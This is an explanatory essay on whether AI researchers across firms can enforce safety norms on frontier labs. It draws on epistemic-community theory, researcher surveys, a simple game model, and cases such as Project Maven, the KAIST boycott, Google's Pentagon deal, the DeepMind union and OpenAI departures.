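# AI researchers as a cross-firm community enforcing safety norms

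## What an epistemic community is, and whether AI researchers form one

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Scholars of international relations use the term to explain how scientists and economists shape agreements between governments. Researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) may form one. Even at competing companies, they read the same papers, go to the same conferences, change employers often and sometimes sign the same letters. Since 2018 they have protested against military contracts, left one company to found another, threatened to resign together and asked for the right to warn the public.

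Most of these episodes concerned a safety norm, a shared expectation about how companies should develop or release AI, whether or not any law requires it. The companies are mostly frontier labs, which train the most capable models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab that follows a burdensome norm alone risks losing ground to one that ignores it, so a network of researchers across companies might uphold norms that no single company's management will. To enforce a norm, the network's members would have to notice what a company had done, judge that it broke the norm, and penalize the company. Whether they can do this depends on how far they agree and what they can withhold.

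### Haas's definition and the arms controllers

The political scientist Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, traces the term "epistemic community" to the sociologist Burkart Holzner, who used it in 1968. Later scholars mostly kept Peter Haas's definition. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, described "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" whose knowledge carries authority when governments make policy in that domain. Its members share four things. They share principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act. They share causal beliefs about which practices produce the problems in their field and which measures would relieve them. They share notions of validity, the tests of good evidence that the community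 sets for itself. And they share a policy enterprise, in which they apply their competence to a particular set of problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

All four must be present. Members of an interest group share values and a goal but need not agree on causes. According to Haas, an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if the evidence turned against its causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the international dispute over whaling, the scientists who studied whales were the epistemic community, not the industry's managers or the environmental campaigners. Members of a profession share methods and a body of knowledge but not necessarily political values. Economists are a profession, and Keynesians, who also agree on what governments ought to do, can be an epistemic community within it.

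On Haas's account, an epistemic community begins to gain influence when a government faces a problem it does not understand, often after a shock, and cannot tell which policy would serve its interests. The government turns to specialists, who explain the causes, describe the likely results of each policy and rule some out. They may also change how the government sees its own interests. If members of the community then take posts in ministries and international bodies, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis.

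Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traces this process in nuclear arms control. Nobody had lived through a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders relied on theories and abstract models to anticipate one. A community of American scientists and strategists supplied those theories and models. Some worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, and others sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee. Jerome Wiesner, who joined that committee, had earlier directed the staff of a government study of defence against nuclear attack. The study convinced him that no defence, however large, would prevent an enormous loss of life in a major war as long as the Soviet Union tried to match American efforts.

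Reasoning of this kind led to the idea that two hostile powers could both be safer if they agreed to limit their weapons, and that missile defences might make things worse, since each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. The American government chose these ideas as its basis for negotiation. They spread from the United States, where they had been worked out, to the Soviet Union, and became part of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted both countries' missile defences.

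Adler described the arms control community as "an aggregation of several factions" with enough common ground to stand together against intellectual and political rivals. Some scientists who preferred outright disarmament backed arms control as a temporary measure. The case suggests that experts who agree on one measure can prevail even if they disagree about much else, which is encouraging for AI, where disagreement is common.

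### Advising a government, constraining an employer

The parallel is weaker when it comes to power. Haas's experts advised governments that were unsure what to do, while AI researchers who object to a release are trying to constrain the company that pays them. Its executives may know the technical facts as well as the researchers do. They can accept that a safety test is valuable and still skip it because a competitor is about to launch. More information does not settle such a dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the company should give up.

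Cross reports two objections to Haas's concept. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that epistemic communities are drawn into political activism and end up bargaining like everyone else, and Ronald Krebs suspects that members may be serving their own careers or interests. Both objections are stronger for people who hold shares in the company they want to restrain. Haas quotes the sociologist Joseph Ben-David on how effectively scientific communities control their members with a minimum of informal sanctions. But those sanctions act on individuals, and a colleague's disapproval affects a company only if the company needs that colleague's work or good opinion.

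Cross widens the concept in a direction that helps here, since the experts in the 2013 version persuade companies and other private bodies as well as states, and their communities can be strong or weak. Condensing a review by Anthony Zito of what other scholars had found, Cross grouped the circumstances in which experts persuade under five headings. Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, then asked how the AI community in American and European labs measured up to each:

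- *Scope conditions.* Experts do better when an issue is uncertain and politically prominent. AI was both, and Belfield expected it to stay technically complex even as its novelty wore off.
- *Political opportunity structure.* They need access to the people who decide and a sense of what other players will do. AI researchers could reach both executives and ministers, and at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons they had correctly anticipated the positions of national delegations.
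- *Phase in the policy process.* Experts have more effect early, while the terms of a debate are open, and in its technocratic stages. From 2015 onwards researchers had helped to set the terms in which governments discussed safe and beneficial AI.
- *Policy field coherence.* It helps to have respected numbers, a subject closer to natural than to social systems, and aims that fit the norms of existing institutions. Data existed on bias and on error rates in machine learning. For the humanitarian effects of weapons that no army had yet deployed there was nothing comparable.
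- *Coalition building.* A community gains from being more cohesive and surer of its aims than its rivals. Belfield thought the AI community was, while doubting that this would last in the argument over military work.

Belfield judged that all five favoured researchers in 2020, although the window of influence "may be shrinking" as positions hardened. The assessment seems generous on the fit with institutional norms. A request that a company publish ethical principles fits easily with how companies already behave. Only requests that conflict with that behaviour, such as a request to delay a profitable product, test whether a community can enforce anything.

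Persuasion was only half of Belfield's framework. The other half came from the study of labour relations, particularly Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman argued that people can respond to an organisation's failings by leaving (exit) or by staying and objecting (voice). Staff who could easily find work elsewhere can make their objections heard partly because the company knows they might leave. Belfield took a definition of bargaining power from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, who describe it as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. By this definition, researchers' leverage is the cost they can credibly impose on a company minus the cost to themselves of imposing it.

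Dau-Schmidt and Ellis list five factors that affect workers' bargaining power, and Belfield found that four of them favoured AI researchers. Technology companies sell services that need constant upkeep, often to consumers, so disputes with staff quickly become public. Google is more exposed to this than Palantir, which relies on a few large clients. The companies also depend on highly skilled staff who are hard to replace. The labour market was tight, and specialists with little or no industry experience were paid $300,000 to $500,000 a year. AI staff also seemed willing to act together. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. Only the structure of bargaining favoured employers, because few staff belonged to unions and non-disclosure agreements limited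 what people could say publicly, even after they left.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had made the main point in a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes: "There aren't enough researchers to go around." He advised researchers who disliked a company's work to take jobs elsewhere. The framework also helped explain recent events, such as Google's 2018 decision not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that thousands of its staff had opposed.

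Belfield left open whether this would continue, concluding that it depended on whether talent stayed scarce and whether the community stayed cohesive. Universities were training more specialists, but demand was growing too, and estimates of the existing pool ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, so supply was very uncertain. Newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might feel less bound to one another, or courses in AI ethics might make them more willing to object. A company gains from substitution, which means getting another team or another firm to do work that its own people have refused. Belfield considered only human substitutes, but AI systems that carry out research themselves would be another kind.

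### How far AI researchers agree

Cohesion is the easier of Belfield's two questions to check, because several groups have since asked AI researchers about their views or mapped their collaborations. The four parts of Haas's definition are a way to organize that evidence.

The evidence that AI researchers form an epistemic community is strongest for shared values. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, drew on the literature about epistemic communities and predicted that AI researchers would play a role like that of the experts who developed norms for nuclear weapons and for chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer. A strong majority of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority, and opposition to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons was overwhelming. Opposition to work on other military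 uses was weaker, especially for logistics. These answers are old by the field's standards, and giving priority to safety research is easy to favour because it doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything.

Causal beliefs vary much more, and the surveys seem at first to contradict each other. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at about 5%, according to AlexChalk's summary, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). A University College London team got what looks like a very different answer in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed more than 4,000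 researchers because they suspected that a few powerful voices were dominating the debate. The survey took place in the summer of 2024, according to the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). It included an open question about what worried respondents most about AI.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam coded 3,718 answers, largely by hand, and found that 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and stay under human direction, came up in 4.0% of answers. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment together account for at most 12% of answers, since one answer could fall under several categories.

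However, the two surveys asked different things. A researcher can think that AI has a one-in-twenty chance of ending in catastrophe and still name fraud or propaganda as the greatest worry, because these are already happening. The London figure therefore shows that extreme risk is seldom what comes to mind first, in industry or in academia, where Karanam found the same proportion, but it does not show that 97% of researchers dismiss extreme risk. For understanding enforcement, what researchers worry about most may be more useful to know than whether they dismiss extreme risk, because people rarely risk their jobs over a lesser concern.

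One explanation for the spread is that many researchers have never looked closely at the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the core ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Familiarity may produce concern, but it is just as possible that worried people read more about AI safety, and the correlation cannot show which is true. The paper leans towards the view that familiarity produces concern, and likens scepticism about AI safety to scepticism about climate science.

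Some of the sceptics object to the evidence itself, which bears on Haas's notions of validity. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered a survey on extinction risk and later regretted it. He is quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* as saying that the questions encouraged speculation without specifying any mechanism. Dietterich complained in the same article that the questions were about how much to worry, when they should have supported a careful analysis of risks. Adler's strategists also reasoned about an event that nobody had observed, but their government accepted their models as the best guide available. AI researchers have not agreed on what the equivalent would be.

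Researchers who share beliefs about the technology do not always want the same policies either. Many who worry about catastrophe do so because they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and some of them ask for restraint. But Tech Brew (2025) reported that respondents to the London survey who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks.

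Cross would regard who works with whom as central, since on that account cohesion grows out of professional contact. Two research communities study the harms of AI. The safety community concentrates on loss of control, deceptive systems and catastrophe, and the ethics community on bias, accountability and harms that AI is already causing. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 on safety or ethics, then mapped the co-authors. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within a single community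 rose to 90.7%.

Co-authorship measures contact, though, and people who never write together may still want the same rule. The sorting was also rough, since by the same keyword count 51% of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. The study also left out preprints, where much safety research first appears. It shows that the two communities seldom work together, but not whether they would oppose each other over a particular norm.

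*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) addresses that question more directly, using 3,555 papers, including preprints. A language model scored how much each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% fell into the disengagement category. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other field, and 59 tried to bring the two together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper on a narrow technical problem gets the same score if it just has no reason to mention the other field. Disengagement on this scale looks more like specialisation than hostility. The two fields also shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and the weakness of existing governance.

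AI researchers as a whole resemble Haas's economists, a profession with common training but no common programme. A smaller group within the profession, concerned with safety and well represented at some frontier labs, comes much closer to the definition of an epistemic community. This group can find allies among other researchers when a norm does not depend on a view about extinction. For example, safety researchers, ethics researchers and many sceptics could support a demand that labs disclose how they test their models. But to support a demand that labs stop because the next model might kill everyone, researchers would have to accept a causal belief that a large part of the profession does not hold.

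Several groups fall outside even this looser agreement. Sceptics of extreme risk are the most visible in the surveys. Advocates of open weights want developers to publish the numerical parameters of their models so that anyone can run and alter them. They may share the concern about safety but oppose a norm of caution before release, because they see danger in a few companies holding the technology and think the norm would keep it with those companies. The third group is staff at labs that put less emphasis on safety. Haas observed that members of an epistemic community join organisations that reflect their beliefs. If concerned researchers do this, they gather at the labs that already listen to them, and the labs most likely to break a norm employ the fewest people who would object.

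The same difficulty arises with Chinese labs. Their researchers belong to the profession in the sense that they publish at the same conferences and read the same work. But they have different employers and live under different laws, and Belfield's account of bargaining power was about the United States and Europe. None of the survey figures above is broken down by lab, in China or elsewhere, so how far a norm popular in San Francisco extends to researchers at Chinese labs is largely guesswork.

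### Two labs and one safeguard

A simple game shows why it matters that some labs lie outside the community. Suppose two labs each decide whether to keep a safeguard that delays release, such as a month of testing. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3 (the numbers are only illustrative). If only one skips it, that lab reaches the market first and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both skip it, neither gains a lead, both carry more risk, and each gets 1. The payoffs are symmetric, so one table covers both labs.

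| What the rival does | Payoff from keeping the safeguard | Payoff from skipping it | Payoff from skipping it when staff impose a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the safeguard | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Skips the safeguard | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Without pressure from staff, each lab does better by skipping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival is not. Both labs therefore skip the safeguard and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a collective-action problem, and it arises even if the managers of both labs sincerely value the safeguard.

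Suppose researchers at both labs would respond to a skipped safeguard by resigning, refusing the work or damaging the company's name with recruits, and that this would lower their lab's payoff by 2. Keeping the safeguard is then the better choice whatever the other lab does. It yields 3 rather than 2 if the other lab keeps its safeguard, and 0 rather than −1 if the other lab skips. Both labs therefore keep the safeguard and get 3, and neither incurs the penalty. Management might even welcome the threat, since it makes it safe to keep a safeguard that management would have liked to keep anyway.

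If only one lab's researchers can penalize their employer for skipping the safeguard, that lab keeps it. The rival's payoffs have not changed, so it skips the safeguard and gets 4 instead of 3. The careful lab gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it would have had if nobody had objected, and the rival takes the lead. In this version of the game, an executive who tells protesting staff that they are handing the market to a more reckless competitor is right, even if the executive is also making excuses.

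Any penalty above 1 would deter both labs from skipping a safeguard, because a lab gains 1 by skipping in either row of the table. But if researchers notice a skipped safeguard only part of the time, the company will multiply the penalty by its chance of being caught, so a penalty of 2 deters only when that chance is better than one half. If managers can replace the people who leave, the penalty shrinks again. The staff also face a collective-action problem of their own, within the one between the labs, because researchers who resign in protest lose salary, shares and influence over the next decision, and each would do better if colleagues resigned instead.

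Labs that face each other repeatedly might keep the safeguard without their staff's help. Each could keep it for as long as the other did, and skip it for good after a breach. A lab that skipped would gain 1 once and then lose 2 in every later round, receiving 1 where it could have had 3. If a payoff one round later is worth a fraction *d* of the same payoff today, those losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the gain of 1 when *d* is greater than one third. Moderately patient labs would meet that condition. But each must be able to see what the other has done, and a lab that expects the next model to decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

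The game yields three tests for any attempt by researchers to hold AI companies to a norm. The first is whether researchers at rival firms share the norm, so that any lab that breaks it faces objections. The second is whether people who would object can see a breach in time to act. The third is whether their protest would hurt the company more than the breach helps it, even after the company replaces the people it can, and whether they would still protest given what they could lose.

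## Two campaigns against military AI in 2018: Google's Project Maven and the KAIST boycott

In the spring of 2018, AI researchers and engineers challenged two institutions over military work. Google employees objected to their company's work on a Pentagon contract, and academics in 30 countries threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university they suspected of developing autonomous weapons. Both institutions gave way within three months. But in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build weapons, and a year later it signed a much broader military agreement than the one its staff had opposed.

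### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 as its first major attempt to use technology companies' AI for military purposes. Analysts could not keep up with the footage from the military's 1,100 drones, so the Pentagon wanted software to help them interpret it and improve the targeting of air strikes against Islamic State. According to The Intercept (2018), Google won the contract in September 2017 and tried to conceal its role by working through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. Executives later played down the deal, saying it was worth only $9 million, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Fortune (2018) reported that Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, was also trying to break into a government market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

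Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the Maven contract in March 2018. In April more than 3,100 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the number later passed 4,000. They wanted Google to cancel Maven and to adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They wrote that the project would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). About a dozen employees resigned. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter calling on Google to end the contract and on its parent company, Alphabet, to stay out of military technology.

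On 1 June Greene told the cloud division that Google would not renew the 18-month contract when it expired. She conceded that the backlash had driven the decision, according to The Washington Times (2018), which was relaying Gizmodo's account of the meeting. Staff had asked Google to cancel the contract, but the work would continue until March 2019. Google also did not rule out other military contracts involving AI.

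The following week Pichai published AI Principles in which Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This promise, too, was narrower than the employees' demand. It covered technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, and Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Software that picks out objects in drone footage does not injure anyone by itself, so Google could have argued that Maven complied with the principles.

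### Why Google gave way

Google depended on scarce specialists and on consumers, the two vulnerabilities that Belfield stressed. The resignations alone can't have hurt much, because Alphabet had about 85,000 employees. But the 4,000 signatories were nearly 5% of that workforce, and Google could not know how many of them were prepared to leave. It also had to think about graduates choosing between Google and its competitors.

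The contract was small compared with this risk. Alphabet's revenue in 2017 was about $111 billion. The $9 million contract was less than 0.01% of that, and even $250 million a year would have been about 0.2%. Google had little to lose in the short run by giving up the work, and newspapers covered the dispute for as long as it continued.

Surprise probably helped the employees as well. Belfield suggests that Google's management and the Pentagon thought they were negotiating only with each other, and had not expected to need the employees' agreement too. Staff could not count on surprise again. They had also depended on journalists to expose the contract, six months after Google won it.

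In August 2018 employees learned of another secret project, a censored search engine for China called Dragonfly, and began a new letter. Two of them complained in an email, which Belfield quotes, that fighting each dubious project as it came up was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Their complaint was reasonable, because employees who protest only after a leak can't stop projects that stay secret.

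### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) opened a research centre with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company that makes cluster munitions. A Korean newspaper reported that the centre would be "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". According to IFLScience, a post that later disappeared listed an unmanned submarine and AI-based command systems among the centre's projects.

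Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, organised a boycott in response. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces the open letter of 4 April, in which more than 50 researchers said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any project involving it. The boycott would last until the university's president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known people in the field, and a professor at Nanjing University in China, but nobody at a South Korean institution.

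The signatories had already asked KAIST for this assurance but had not received it. The university replied within hours of the boycott becoming public, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied any intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and promised not to conduct research on weapons without meaningful human control. In a statement quoted in Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*, Shin said the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. Fortune (2018) reported that Walsh still had "a few question marks" but thought the university had "responded appropriately". The signatories called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it.

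The Google employees used what Hirschman called voice, backed by a few exits. The KAIST signatories did not work for the university, so they could not resign or refuse an assignment, but they could withhold their collaboration, which a university with international ambitions needs. They risked much less than an employee who defies a manager, since each gave up only some visits and joint projects with one institution.

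However, KAIST gave up less than Google. Shin promised not to do something that the university said it had never planned, and the centre stayed open with the same partner. The signatories could not inspect the centre's work, and research on unmanned navigation could be used for weapons as well as cargo ships. The boycott got KAIST to endorse the norm in public, which would make any later breach more embarrassing, but it is unknown whether the boycott changed any research.

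A similar boycott would probably hurt a frontier lab less than it would have hurt KAIST, because the labs employ many of the leading researchers and can do without most academic visitors. But they need recruits, so the nearest equivalent would be researchers elsewhere refusing to work at an offending lab.

### Google's return to military work

Google was less tolerant of protest by 2024. Employees had been campaigning against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The customers include Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, by Biddle (2026). In April 2024 protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California. Police arrested nine of them, and Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following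 week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count. Google said the protesters had disrupted their colleagues' work, and it kept the contract. The sit-ins were more disruptive than a petition, so its responses in 2018 and 2024 are not directly comparable, but employees considering a protest now had to weigh the risk of dismissal.

A month later about 200 people at DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. In February 2025 Google instead removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. In a blog post, Hassabis and a colleague argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security.

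In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees had signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about 1,000. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, Fortune, 2026) reports that the agreement contains language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts said the Pentagon had no enforceable duty to respect it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that interfered with lawful government use.

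Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had tried private persuasion. In an article for Transformer, Turner described writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered instead. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied. Turner also hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would threaten to leave, and wrote in the newsletter turntrout that Dean "could have stopped the deal but didn't". Both Dean and Hassabis had signed a pledge in 2018 to take no part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody can know whether Dean could have stopped the deal, but it is plausible. If leverage depends on being hard to replace, a few senior people may have more of it than a thousand signatories, though they also tend to have the most to lose. Turner resigned and published *Why I Left Google DeepMind* in July 2026.

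Alphabet now had about 190,000 employees, so 1,000 signatures were about 0.5% of the workforce, a tenth of the share that signed against Maven in 2018. Part of the decline was due to employees not knowing about the deal. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues were unaware of it because management had never announced it, and that some had not heard of the letter either. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Belfield had listed mailing lists and chat rooms among the tools that made the earlier campaigns possible. Nolan also thought that layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' position.

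Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier by 2026. Google was one of eight companies that the Pentagon named on 1 May as having agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Anthropic had rejected the "any lawful purpose" terms, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk and ordering military contractors to stop using its products. Google's executives could now point to a competitor that the government was punishing for refusing, whereas in 2018 the company could leave Maven and lose only the revenue.

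The technology also made it harder for staff to object. Engineers on Maven could refuse to build a tool meant for a particular military task. Gemini, Google's main AI product, is a general-purpose model, so staff who want to keep it from the military would have to stop working on it altogether. They are also unlikely to find out how the Pentagon uses it. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how its models were deployed and to have no power to veto a use, according to a Chinese summary of the interview (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, "I feel ashamed of my work"). Google replied that it reviews such contracts against its AI Principles and gives staff safe channels for raising concerns.

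### The union at DeepMind

Staff at DeepMind in London began unionising in February 2025 to try to recover their leverage, when Google withdrew its 2018 promise about weapons. In May 2026 they asked management to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, for about 1,000 employees. The CWU announced that 98% of voters had backed the request, but Fortune reported that only CWU members at DeepMind had taken part (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The organisers wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 promise, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. They also planned research strikes, in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

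Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily on 20 May but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Staff felt after the talks that management was not taking them seriously. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot on recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relayed a WIRED article. Google maintained that it had acted in good faith throughout. A third union, Prospect, had meanwhile won permission to speak to Google's employees across the UK, according to *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, by Kelly (2026).

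The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) described DeepMind's argument that a union could negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts the company accepts. British law supports much of this argument. A union that wins recognition through the committee gains a right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and can bargain over other subjects only if the employer agrees. Winning the ballot would therefore give staff no say over military work, but it would give them an organisation through which they could threaten to strike. British law also limits the purposes for which unions may call strikes.

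Steinhorn's newsletter belongs to The Worker Agency, which campaigns for workers, so it may overstate the staff's leverage. Still, it reported that DeepMind had not laid anyone off for years and worried about people leaving. If so, the scarcity of staff was not enough to stop the Pentagon deal, though it may have helped with a smaller demand. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October over the military contracts, published a DeepMind employment agreement containing a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbids current and former employees to criticise the company. After the publicity, DeepMind was considering changes to these clauses, according to Steinhorn. That would make it easier for employees to object in public but would not change the military contracts.

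### Did the protest only move the work?

Another company was always very likely to do the work Google's staff had refused. The Intercept (2019) reported that other technology giants had sought the Maven contract. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, took up much of the work, and in 2024 the US Army awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million for the software that grew out of Maven. Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had also won Maven work after Google left, worth about $50 million between them. On this reading, the protest changed little except which companies did the work, as in the two-lab game when only one lab's staff can penalize their employer and the rival takes the business.

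The opposing view is that the protest delayed the military's use of AI and made it more expensive. Belfield wrote in 2020 that activism had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the Pentagon and American technology companies. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, though it also lacked some of the required security certifications. Google agreed to put Gemini on classified networks eight years after the Maven dispute ended. The interruption was shorter for more ordinary services, since by December 2022 Google had won a share of the cloud contract that replaced JEDI.

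The protest delayed Google, but there is much weaker evidence that it delayed the Pentagon. Google kept working on Maven until its contract expired, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find replacements. The military may have received worse software than Google would have built, or paid more for it, but establishing that would require comparing Palantir's product with one that Google never made. Any such effect had probably faded by 2026, when eight companies were willing to supply AI for classified work.

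How much it matters that another company takes over the work depends on what the objectors wanted. The Maven signatories wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". An employee who wanted to avoid taking part in killing got much of that when Google left the project, even though Palantir continued the work. Substitution is a more serious problem for norms meant to stop any lab from releasing a dangerous model, because the public is no safer if one lab's researchers persuade it to hold back such a model and a competitor releases an equally dangerous one.

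## From OpenAI to Anthropic: what researchers take with them when they change labs

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020 with a handful of colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Unlike Google's staff, who had tried to change what their employer did, Amodei's group set up a lab where they could make the rules themselves. Amodei had helped build GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, so the group also knew how to compete with OpenAI.

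Movement between labs could help enforce safety norms in three ways. A lab may behave better to avoid losing researchers. Those who leave may take safety practices to their next employer. And former colleagues may keep talking, so researchers at one lab hear what another is doing.

### The founding of Anthropic

The parting was friendly in public. OpenAI (2020) announced that it supported the move, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with the founders. The founders had told OpenAI that their project would probably involve less product development and more research.

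Later accounts of the departure are less warm. Fortune (2025) attributes it partly to a worry that OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety, and The Decoder traces the disagreement to Microsoft's involvement in OpenAI from 2019. A Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished also cites quarrels over power and credit. In a 2026 interview quoted by Business Today (2026), Amodei explained more bluntly why he had given up on what Hirschman calls voice: "why argue with someone when you don't have the same vision".

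There is little sign that the loss disciplined OpenAI. The company announced at the same time that Mira Murati would oversee research, products and partnerships, and that making AI safer would be a key part of the job. That may have been a concession, but OpenAI had just lost its head of research and would have had to reorganise anyway.

Anthropic's restraint did not hold OpenAI back either. By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, but decided not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won the market, much as the two-lab game predicts when only one lab is careful.

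### OpenAI's losses in 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Both left in May 2024. Leike said he and OpenAI had disagreed about priorities for some time "until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

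Leike's complaint rested on a specific commitment that was unusually easy to check. When OpenAI announced the team in 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company then had. According to The Decoder, OpenAI apparently broke that promise, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. He was well informed, and a strong competitor was ready to hire him.

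OpenAI responded mostly by changing its governance. Its board set up a safety committee in late May, with Altman as a member. He left the committee in September, by which time it had the power to delay a release. The company did not revive the Superalignment team or publicly renew the 20% promise. Like Leike, former board member Helen Toner criticized OpenAI in May, saying that Altman had misled the board about safety. Fortune (2024) suggested that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic to recruit. The committee was probably a response to all of this, and it required less of the company than giving up a fifth of its computing power would have.

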